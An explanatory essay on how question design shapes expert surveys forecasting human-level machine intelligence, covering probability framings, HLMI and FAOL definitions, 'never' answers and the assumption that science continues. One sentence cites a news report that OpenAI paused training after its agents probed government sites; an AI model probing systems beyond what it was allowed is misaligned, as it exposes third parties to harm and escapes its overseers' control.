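# How question design shapes expert surveys on human-level machine intelligence

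## What do these surveys ask, and how do experts answer?

Since the 1970s, researchers have asked experts, mostly artificial intelligence (AI) scientists, when machines will match or surpass people. This milestone is called human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, in the longest-running series of surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Press reports and policy papers usually quote one year from each survey, but many respondents gave probabilities for several dates instead. The published year is hard to interpret without knowing how those probabilities work.

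### One person's forecast

A respondent might think the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090 (the numbers are invented). A smooth line through these three points, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, is a cumulative probability curve. Its height at any year is the chance, in her view, that the milestone has arrived by then. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2045 has also happened by 2046.

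Her median date is 2045, meaning she gives even odds that human-level machine intelligence will arrive by then. This is a weaker claim than predicting that it will arrive in 2045, which may not even be the year she considers most likely. She puts 40 percentage points on the fifteen years between 2030 and 2045 and another 40 on the following forty-five years, so the average probability per year is three times as high in the earlier period. A colleague who gives 45% by 2030 and 55% by 2060 could have the same median but assign very different probabilities to other dates. She also leaves 10% for arrival after 2090 or, if she thinks it possible, never.

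Three pairs of year and probability are only three points on the curve. Her answer for 2060 should fall between 50% and 90%, but the pairs don't determine where. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes two steps for turning such answers into a published curve, both of which require judgement. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to each person's pairs and then combines the distributions.

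The word "median" is ambiguous in these surveys because each respondent also has their own median, the year by which they put the probability at 50%. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put these 50% years in order and report the middle one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, instead average all the individual probability curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%, which was 2047 for their 2023 survey. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), calls the 2047 figure a "median estimate", which a reader could easily but wrongly take to mean that half the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one.

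### Three ways to answer

The simplest format is a multiple-choice list of time periods. Cybernews, an online publication, used this format to poll 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% said nobody can build it.

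In total, about two-thirds of the respondents said that AGI was either already here or due within five years. These percentages are shares of people. Respondents weren't asked for probabilities, so the total doesn't mean that they see a two-thirds chance of AGI within five years. The invented respondent would presumably tick whichever box contained 2045, and the data would not include her 10% chance of arrival by 2030 or her long tail after 2060. However, a list of periods is quick to answer and has an obvious place for a "never" box.

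In the fixed-probabilities framing, surveyors ask for the year in which the chance of human-level machine intelligence reaches a given level. The invented respondent would answer 2030 for a 10% chance, 2045 for 50% and 2090 for 90%. Some questionnaires ask for a number of years from now instead of a calendar year, which is equivalent.

In the fixed-years framing, the surveyors instead name a future year, and the respondent gives the probability of arrival by then. Suppose that in 2026 someone asks our respondent about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, or 2036, 2046 and 2076. If straight lines join the three points on her curve, she should answer about 26%, 51% and 78%. These numbers are new because the surveyors asked about different points on the curve, not because her belief has changed.

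A perfectly consistent respondent would answer that way. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out that the two framings are logically equivalent except for the points they sample, yet real respondents give later dates when they are given a year and asked for a probability. They averaged the two framings because there was no clear guidance on which produces more accurate forecasts.

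### What has to arrive

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has two versions of its main milestone. In the first, HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must "think feasibility, not adoption" and ignore any part of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself (the questionnaire's example is being accepted on a jury).

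Each part of this definition affects the date. "Every" means that a single difficult task can delay the milestone by decades. "More cheaply" excludes a machine that does superb work but costs ten times a worker's wage. Because adoption does not count, HLMI could arrive well before employers replace anybody, if law, habit or the cost of reorganising a firm slows them down. In questions on narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts defines "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

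The second milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition again excludes any intrinsic advantage of being human and any question of adoption. FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to "carry out the task better and more ...".

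The definitions of HLMI and FAOL look similar, but researchers have put FAOL decades later than HLMI in every round. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could take over four particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question has no such lead-in questions, but it includes an instruction, absent from the FAOL question, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

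Müller and Bostrom use "HLMI" for an easier milestone than ESPAI does. Their definition requires a machine to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI changes "most" to "every" and requires machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts started from the earlier definition and deliberately made it more demanding. Other things being equal, Müller and Bostrom's respondents should therefore name earlier years. If they do not, they may be more sceptical, opinions may have changed between the surveys, or respondents may not consider the wording of a definition very closely.

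### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It counts anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. For the first round, Grace and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at the machine-learning conferences NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML in 2015. They reached 1,634 people, of whom 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the pool to six venues by adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It contacted about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Grace and her colleagues report that respondents from the four added venues held views similar to those from the original two, so the wider pool should not have changed the forecast dates much by itself.

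The latest round has 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the previous year's 2,778 respondents. According to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, so anyone who quotes the 2024 round as current opinion is quoting views from some 21 months earlier, and the field changed a great deal in between.

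Sampling authors leaves out researchers who don't publish. Portfolio reports that the surveyors suspect their sample contains too few researchers from frontier companies, since these companies have published less and less at the venues surveyed. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents know AI research but may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect progress.

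With response rates between 10% and 21%, the larger worry is that people with strong opinions reply more often. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation guards against this by writing to each author individually, paying respondents, sending reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only around one in ten of the population, which limits the effect on the results. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate, and those who replied expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a sample representative in this respect would have given a somewhat earlier date. These steps cannot rule out bias from traits that AI Impacts could not look up,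 such as how excited a person is about AI.

The surveys assign questions to respondents at random. Most respondents are asked about HLMI and a smaller group about FAOL; the 2023 analysis used 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Separately, half of the respondents get the fixed-years framing and half get the fixed-probabilities framing. Each person keeps the same framing throughout the survey to avoid confusion. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the fixed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the fixed probabilities were 10%, 50% and 90%.

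AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the sample. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Critics have sometimes mistaken the small number of answers to a given question for a sign that respondents skipped it.

ESPAI is so useful for studying question design because it randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. The groups differ only by chance, in optimism as well as in age or employer. If one group of several hundred people gives much later dates than another, the question is responsible. It is harder to tell which part of the question is responsible when the versions differ in several ways. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions differ in only one respect, but the HLMI and FAOL versions differ in their wording, the questions that come before them and the instruction about science.

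### The designs compared

Surveys can differ in whom they ask, which makes their results harder to compare. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, gave the same questionnaire to people at three conferences in 2018: ICML, the general AI conference IJCAI, and HLAI, a meeting devoted to human-level AI. Every forecast differed by a statistically significant amount between conferences. Those who attended HLAI expected faster progress and were more confident in their forecasts. So a survey held at a gathering of enthusiasts can produce earlier dates than a survey of machine-learning authors, even if the questionnaires are identical.

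One remedy is to survey the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers who had presented at ICML or NeurIPS, and recontacted respondents from the 2016 ESPAI (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). To their knowledge, no one had recontacted earlier respondents for forecasts of AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project.

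The table compares these designs with some older ones. AI@50 was a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. Baum and colleagues polled a small group of specialists in 2009. Entries with an asterisk come from general accounts of a survey and still need checking against its questionnaire. "Not established" means the point is open.

| Survey | Milestone | Answer format | "Never" offered? | Stated assumption |
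|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie (1973) | Computer with the intelligence of an adult human* | List of periods* | Not established | Not established |
| AI@50 (2006) | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence* | List of periods* | Yes* | Not established |
| Baum and colleagues (held 2009) | Several, including passing the Turing test* | Year for a stated probability* | Not established | Different levels of research funding* |
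| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | Machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Year for a stated probability | Yes* | Science continues without major negative disruption* |
| ESPAI (2016, 2022, 2023, 2024) | HLMI (every task) or FAOL (every occupation) | Year for a stated probability, or probability for a stated year, assigned at random | Not established | HLMI: science continues without major negative disruption. FAOL: no such instruction |
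| Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2018) | AI able to automate 90%, or 99%, of the tasks that people are paid to do | Year for a stated probability* | Not established | Not established |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Human-level machine intelligence* | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| LEAP (2026) | AGI | Chance of arrival before 2100, then a date* | Not for the date, since the assumption excludes it | For the date: arrival before 2100* |

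Almost no two rows use the same milestone, and the respondents differ too. The difference between a date given in 2013 and one given in 2023 therefore combines at least three changes: in opinion, in respondents and in the question. Only comparisons within ESPAI, where AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical from round to round, come close to isolating the change in opinion.

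## What does a "never" answer mean, and how much does it move the reported dates?

Several surveys let people answer "never" instead of giving a year. Analysts must then decide how to treat these answers, because "never" cannot be averaged with years. For Müller and Bostrom's survey, a rough calculation suggests that this decision moves the date for a 50% chance by about two years and the date for a 90% chance by about 25 years.

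### What people mean by "never"

Müller and Bostrom, who polled participants in the Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI) conference, invited respondents to comment on the questions. The comments are online as PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Few commenters mentioned which boxes they had ticked, but their reasons for doubt varied considerably.

Some respondents answered "never" because they thought human-level machine intelligence was impossible. J. Mark Bishop accepted that machines might match people in narrow professional domains, such as piloting military drones. But he could not "seriously envisage" an algorithm that combined all these domains with a human worker's wider understanding, and he wrote that this forced him to answer "never". He cited the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both critics of the idea that a computer program could think as people do.

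Others doubted that anyone would build such a machine. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, could not see what incentives there would be to create HLMI with broad capabilities for action. An anonymous respondent compared HLMI with holidays on the moon, a fantasy that most people have dropped, and did not expect it to remain a research priority for long. Müller and Bostrom asked when HLMI would "exist", so "never" was the right answer for someone who thought that engineers could build it but would choose not to. Respondents to ESPAI are told to think about feasibility, so the same person would have more reason to name a year there.

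A "never" answer can also mean "not for a very long time". In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled AI researchers about superintelligence, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one reply: "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another researcher with the same belief might well tick "never", particularly on Etzioni's form, where the last dated option began only 25 years ahead. "Never" is less likely to have this meaning in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which offered years up to 5000.

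Some people object to the question. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to answer the questionnaire, which he considered biased and "a waste of time". Rolf Pfeifer found it extremely hard to do better than guess. Mate Toth thought progress was too unpredictable for the questions to mean much. The date question offered years and "never" but no "don't know", so a person without an opinion had to make up a year, tick "never" or leave the answer blank.

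Tom Ziemke raised a different problem. He wanted the questionnaire to include the statement "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved" and, separately, a stronger one for people convinced that it never would be. A single "never" box groups a sceptic who gives HLMI a 40% chance with one who gives it none. Ziemke was writing about the survey's opening question, on promising research approaches. The question on dates did separate doubt from conviction to some extent, because it had a "never" box for each of its three probabilities.

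### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and about May 2013. The first was participants in the 2011 PT-AI conference, who were mostly theorists, many of them critical of large claims about AI. The second was people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012, who were mostly technical and committed to building general AI. The third was members of EETN, the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. The fourth, TOP100, was the hundred most cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom emailed each person a personal link, except in EETN, where they had to use the mailing list, and they sent two reminders.

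The questionnaire did not use established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because they might have linked it to one camp. The question on research approaches came first, to make respondents think about what HLMI would require before naming a date. Respondents then gave the years by which they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability "for such HLMI to exist". For each probability, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

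| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies. The overall median year for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040, the same as theirs, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

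"Never" was ticked for the 10% chance in 2 replies (1.2%), for 50% in 7 (4.1%) and for 90% in 28 (16.5%). The number rises because "never" means that the respondent's cumulative probability of HLMI never reaches the stated level. A researcher who sees a 70% chance that HLMI will eventually arrive can name a year for 10% and for 50%, but the only correct answer for 90% is "never", even though she thinks HLMI will probably arrive. The same applies to someone who puts the eventual chance at 89%.

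When a survey asks for the year by which human-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, "never" means that the respondent thinks the chance that it will ever arrive is below 50%. Only the same answer to the 10% question, which puts that chance below 10%, comes close to the ordinary meaning of "never".

A consistent person who ticks "never" for 50% will also tick it for 90%. If all respondents were consistent and left no row blank, 142 of them put the eventual chance of HLMI at 90% or more, 21 put it between 50% and 90%, five between 10% and 50%, and two below 10%. On this reading, three-quarters of those who ticked "never" for 90% thought HLMI at least as likely as not. A headline saying that one expert in six had answered "never" would therefore be badly misleading.

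In the same survey's question on research approaches, however, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant this literally should also have ticked "never" in every row of the question on dates, but only two replies have "never" for the 10% row. Perhaps some people used the option to express general doubt, or meant only that none of the listed methods would work. Some may have skipped the question on dates, in which case the counts of dated answers are a little too high. Depending on which question one trusts, between two and about 30 people in this sample were convinced that HLMI will never arrive.

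### Dropping the "never" answers or keeping them

Müller and Bostrom write that the "never" answers did not enter into "the averages above". The tables above that remark give both medians and means, so both probably exclude "never". But elsewhere in the paper they use "average" as another word for the mean, so the medians may include it. They also describe 2040 as the year that splits the respondents in half. If the medians exclude "never", that is true only of the respondents who gave a date. They posted the anonymised answers online, so a recount would show whether the medians include "never".

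Suppose they did drop the "never" answers. The median for 90% is then halfway between the 71st and 72nd of the 142 dated answers, ordered from earliest to latest. If we instead keep all 170 answers and count "never" as later than any date, the median lies between the 85th and 86th answers. Those are still dated answers, but the median has moved 14 places later, to about the 60th percentile of the people who named a year. For 50%, there are 163 dated answers, and the median moves only three and a half places, to about the 52nd percentile.

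Turning places into years requires the individual answers, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Most people named fairly near dates and a few named remote ones, so the answers can be approximated by a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve stretched out to the right. If the curve starts in 2013 and has the published median and mean, its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is about 157 years for the 50% row and 434 years for the 90% row. Müller and Bostrom report 153 and 396, so the curve fits the answers fairly well. The last column of the table is calculated from this curve.

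| Probability | "Never" | Dated answers | Published median | Published mean | Position of the median among dated answers if "never" counts as latest | Estimated median if "never" counts as latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 168 | 2022 | 2036 | 51st percentile | 2022 |
| 50% | 7 | 163 | 2040 | 2081 | 52nd percentile | 2042 |
| 90% | 28 | 142 | 2075 | 2183 | 60th percentile | About 2102 |

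Real answers bunch on round years, so the true shift could be larger or smaller than the estimate, but the contrast between the rows should still hold. The treatment of "never" hardly affects the 50% date, the one people usually quote, but it does affect "very likely by 2075". If Müller and Bostrom kept the "never" answers when they calculated the medians, 2075 is already the later figure, and the median among people who named a year was earlier.

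Without the "never" answers, 2075 is the median among respondents who think HLMI has at least a 90% chance of arriving eventually. They are the most confident members of the sample, so they name earlier dates than the whole sample would. Keeping the "never" answers gives a median for all respondents, which seems better for a figure presented as expert opinion. A surveyor can also report the median of the dated answers together with the share who gave no date, or ask separately whether HLMI will arrive at all.

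The median can include "never" answers because it depends only on the order of the answers, and "never" ranks after every date. If more than half the sample ticked "never", though, there would be no median date to report. A mean depends on the size of every answer, so the analyst would have to choose a year for "never", and the result would depend on that choice. With 142 dated answers that average 2183, counting the 28 "never" answers as the year 3000 gives a mean of about 2318. The year 5000 gives about 2647, and the year 10,000 gives about 3471. No choice is better founded than another, and if "never" stands for infinity, the mean is infinite.

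Even with "never" answers excluded, the means in this survey poorly represent a typical respondent's answer. The mean year for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence is 2081, four decades after the median, because answers can be thousands of years in the future but cannot be earlier than the year of the survey.

Sceptics who refused to take part also affect the date, and changing how "never" answers are handled can't correct for their absence. Müller and Bostrom worried about this, so they randomly picked 28 non-respondents from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and urged them by personal email to reply. Three replied. The two from TOP100 gave much earlier dates than their group, averaging 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI and 2030 for a 90% chance. The one from PT-AI gave later dates than that group's medians. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected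 HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

It is weaker evidence than that, because the other 25 still did not answer, and someone with Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would be among them. Suppose that 40 of the 379 invitations without a reply had gone to people who would have ticked "never" beside 50%. Including them would move the median to about the 65th percentile of the dated answers, which is in the late 2050s on the same lognormal curve. The 40 is hypothetical, but it is only about a tenth of the non-respondents and would move the date far more than the seven recorded "never" answers do.

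### Polls that allow only one answer

When respondents tick one box in a list of periods, "never" is harder to interpret because the answer doesn't show how strong the doubt is. A researcher might give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 20% chance between 10 and 25 years, a 30% chance later than that and a 40% chance of never arriving. If she ticks the most probable box, she ticks "never", although she thinks there is a 60% chance that the milestone will arrive. If she ticks the box that contains her median date, she chooses "more than 25 years". Polls of this kind rarely specify which rule to follow.

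AI@50, the 2006 anniversary conference, had the highest share of "never" answers. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, graduate students funded by DARPA (the American defence research agency) and a few theorists. Asked when machines would first be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning, 50 of the 123 voters (41%) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 23 (19%) expected it within 50 years. The organisers did not publish the votes, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed a selection.

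The median answer was "more than 50 years", both among all 123 voters and among the 73 who did not choose "never". It stayed the same because that option has no upper limit. Excluding the "never" votes did raise the share of voters who expected such machines within 50 years, from 19% to 32%.

A still older poll may not have offered "never" as an answer. Donald Michie's 1973 report covers 67 British and American computer scientists, and the last of the five periods that Müller and Bostrom reproduce from his graph is "more than 50 years". They label his figures as percentages, but these add up to only 62. The figures may be numbers of people instead, in which case five of the 67 did not answer or did not fit any of the periods. If they are percentages, more than a third of the sample is missing. Either way, we can't tell how many respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was unattainable.

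Etzioni's poll led to a public argument about how to count "never". In March 2016, when he was head of the Allen Institute for AI, the AI association AAAI sent his one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honored for a long record of significant contributions. He defined superintelligence as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied (41%). None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

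Etzioni added the last two figures together and described 92.5% of the Fellows as placing superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *MIT Technology Review*, he presented this as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had himself ticked "more than 25 years" in the poll but was still worried. They asked whether one should also ignore climate risks more than 25 years away.

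They also noted that the same data would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable. That figure adds the 67.5% who answered "more than 25 years" to the 7.5% who expected it sooner, instead of to the 25% who answered "never". The 54 people who answered "more than 25 years" can be counted either way because they agree with the "never" group that superintelligence is not close and with the early group that it will come. Both totals are accurate if the report says that 92.5% did not expect superintelligence within 25 years and 75% expected it at some time.

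A respondent who picks a date does not necessarily think human-level AI is inevitable, since they may still see a good chance that it never arrives. Tech Brew (2025) reports that when a survey asked researchers directly, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Disagreeing with that statement does not imply a "never" answer, because someone who thinks AGI is 90% likely should also disagree.

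Dafoe and Russell maintained that Etzioni's results were entirely consistent with Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. Bostrom's own institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), reports that they supported this with a more detailed comparison. The claim is plausible for the dated answers. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a year over 25 years away for a 50% chance of HLMI. Superintelligence is a harder milestone, so most of them would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years" or "never" on Etzioni's form. The "never" answers are harder to compare. In Etzioni's survey, 25% ticked "never", far above the 4.1% who ticked it for a 50% chance in Müller and Bostrom's survey and somewhat above the 16.5% who ticked it for a 90% chance. The difference may come from the harder milestone, the absence of AGI conference enthusiasts from Etzioni's sample, or his use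 of a single answer instead of one for each probability. The surveys differ in all these respects, so nobody can separate the causes.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a Fellow's insulting remark about Bostrom but continued to defend the use of survey data in the debate.

Ten years later, only four of the 103 respondents to the Cybernews poll said that AGI cannot be achieved, while 23 said that it already exists. The median answer is three to five years from now, with or without those four. Few of the others thought the remaining work was routine. Playtech reports that 52.4% considered a fundamental breakthrough necessary, so a researcher can believe that present methods will fail and still not answer "never".

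The drop from 41% to 4% in twenty years doesn't measure how much disbelief has fallen, because the two polls had different questions and different respondents. The AI@50 question covered every aspect of human intelligence, which is a far higher bar than AGI as Cybernews defined it. Opinion has very probably changed, given what AI systems can now do.

Like "never", an "already exists" answer can depend on how a person reads the definition. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the "already exists" group in the Cybernews poll as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI is. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's 2012 questionnaire also differed over the definition. Bishop answered "never" because he took "most human professions" to require one system that could do them all at once. An anonymous respondent wondered whether separately programmed systems would count, and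 thought that if so, the target might already have been reached. Their views of the technology may have been fairly similar. If a survey has no "already exists" option, a person with the second reading has to enter the current year or choose the shortest period listed, and will look like someone who expects a sudden breakthrough.

### What the form allows people to say

Experiments on ordinary opinion surveys show that the answer options offered affect how people respond. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared versions of a question with and without an explicit "don't know" or "no opinion" option. When interviewers offered the option, the share of people giving that answer often rose by around twenty percentage points. Most of these additional people would otherwise have given a substantive answer. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues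 (1985) asked German adults how much television they watched each day, and varied the range of the answer categories. When the categories ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours. When the categories started at "up to two and a half hours" and included several longer ones, 38% did. Respondents seem to have taken the range as a clue to what was normal.

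Respondents have even less to go on when they forecast machine intelligence than when they recall how much television they watched in an evening, so the answer categories may well influence them at least as much. A list that ends at "more than 25 years" could suggest that 25 years is already a long time. It also puts a person who expects superintelligence in 2045 in the same box as one who expects it in 2500.

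The votes at AI@50 are weak evidence about how the list of answers affects the share choosing "never". One question asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. The answers included "100 years or more", and 21% chose "never", about half the share in the question about simulating every aspect of intelligence. But a question about the architecture of the brain had the same categories as the question about intelligence, ending at "more than 50 years", and only 14% chose "never". So the subject of the question probably mattered more than the list. The number of voters also varied, from 89 to 123.

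To measure how a "never" box affects the dates, surveyors would have to show it to a random half of their respondents, as AI Impacts does with its two framings. Without the box, some people would probably name very late years and others would skip the question. Very late years would leave the median roughly where it is when "never" counts as the latest answer. Skipping the question would have the same effect as dropping the "never" answers, and nobody could see how many were missing.

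ESPAI's two framings give a sceptic different ways to express disbelief. In the fixed-years framing, someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can enter 0% for all three years. But the longest horizon is 50 years, so someone certain that HLMI will arrive in 60 years would also enter 0% for all three, and an analyst could not tell which of them meant "never".

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents answer with a number of years, so they cannot answer "never" unless the form has a separate box for it. Without one, someone who puts the eventual chance at 30% can answer truthfully for 10% but not for 50% or 90%. They can leave those spaces empty or write something like 10,000 years, which the analyst cannot distinguish from a sincere forecast.

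AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, combining respondents from both framings. The analysts fitted each person's answers with a curve that eventually rises to 100%, so even a respondent who entered 0% for all three years is counted as expecting HLMI at some point. Such answers make the combined date later.

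## What does a forecast leave out when respondents are told to assume that science continues?

ESPAI asks respondents to forecast human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their answers are therefore conditional forecasts, which give the chance of HLMI by some year if science continues but leave out the chance of a major disruption. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive because she expects a nuclear war first has to set that reason aside.

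Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire contained much the same instruction. AI Impacts kept the condition in its question, which it modelled on theirs (*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Grace points out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that all the HLMI dates she reports depend on it. The FAOL question has no such instruction.

### What counts as a disruption

Hardly anyone would dispute that a world war that destroyed chip factories and universities, or the collapse of organised society, would be a "major" and "negative" disruption, since research of every kind would suffer.

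Regulation is harder to classify. Suppose governments limit the computing power that companies may use to train AI systems. One respondent might say that scientific activity has continued, since chemistry and medicine go on as before, and forecast a later date to allow for the possibility of such a law. Another might regard the law as a major disruption to the only science that matters here, and leave it out of her forecast. The word "negative" makes an internationally agreed pause difficult to classify too, because a researcher who thinks a pause wise may not call it a negative disruption even though it delays the milestone.

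In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused their training again until it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. A respondent could see these pauses as a disruption at a leading developer, or as caution at a single company while most AI research continued.

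Respondents might also disagree about whether the instruction rules out a funding slump, and this could change their forecasts a great deal. In the 2016 round, AI Impacts asked some respondents to imagine that AI research had received half as much money over the previous decade. The median answer, from 68 people, was that there would have been 40% less progress, close to the 50% expected if progress were proportional to funding. If HLMI is 20 years away at the present pace, it is about 33 years away at 60% of that pace. Two respondents who agree about the technology and both expect a lasting slump could therefore give dates 13 years apart because only one of them thinks the instruction rules the slump out.

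Other surveys have excluded different futures. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts, starting in 2011, and AI Impacts describes the dates they gave for human-level AI as "assuming business as usual". That phrase seems to exclude a ban or a slump as well as a war. It also seems to exclude a crash programme, which ESPAI's clause allows because it rules out only negative disruptions. An ESPAI respondent may still count the chance that governments spend heavily on AI, or that AI systems speed up AI research. Since the clause excludes only some of the futures in which progress is slow, it should make most respondents' dates earlier.

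Nobody has measured how much the instruction to assume that science continues changes respondents' forecasts. AI Impacts could find out by omitting the instruction from the HLMI question for a random half of its respondents, but it has included it in every version.

### Converting the forecast

The invented respondent from earlier gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2045. Suppose she gave that answer assuming that science continues, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will continue until then. If a disruption would prevent HLMI from arriving by 2045, her unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

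If HLMI might arrive despite a disruption, a second term is necessary:

P(HLMI by 2045) = P(science continues) × P(HLMI if it continues) + P(disruption) × P(HLMI if there is a disruption)

With a 20% chance of HLMI even in a disrupted world, the total is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 44%.

Timing also matters, because a war in 2044 can't prevent a machine built in 2035. The 40% is therefore a little too low unless every disruption comes before HLMI would have arrived. We can estimate the effect on her whole forecast by assuming that the risk of disruption is the same each year from 2026, that it doesn't depend on how close HLMI is, and that a disruption ends progress for good. A 20% risk by 2045 is then about 1.2% a year. Drawing straight lines between the points on her curve, starting from zero in 2026, gives the forecasts below.

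| | If science continues | Counting the risk of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2030 | 10% | About 10% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2045 | 50% | About 45% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2090 | 90% | About 70% |
| Year in which the chance reaches 50% | 2045 | About 2053 |

Without the clause, her near-term forecast barely changes, because there is little time for anything to go wrong, but she no longer has a 90% date. Her unconditional chance of HLMI ever arriving is below 75%, so if Müller and Bostrom had asked her without the clause, the right answer in the 90% row would have been "never". Some respondents to their survey may have been able to name a year for 90% only because of the clause.

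A published ESPAI date can't be converted the same way, because the published results don't include respondents' estimates of how likely a disruption was, so readers have to supply their own. Multiplying the 2023 survey's 50% by the chance of no disruption before 2047 gives about 48% for a reader who puts the risk of disruption at 5%, and 30% for one who puts it at 40%.

### Is the clause a good idea?

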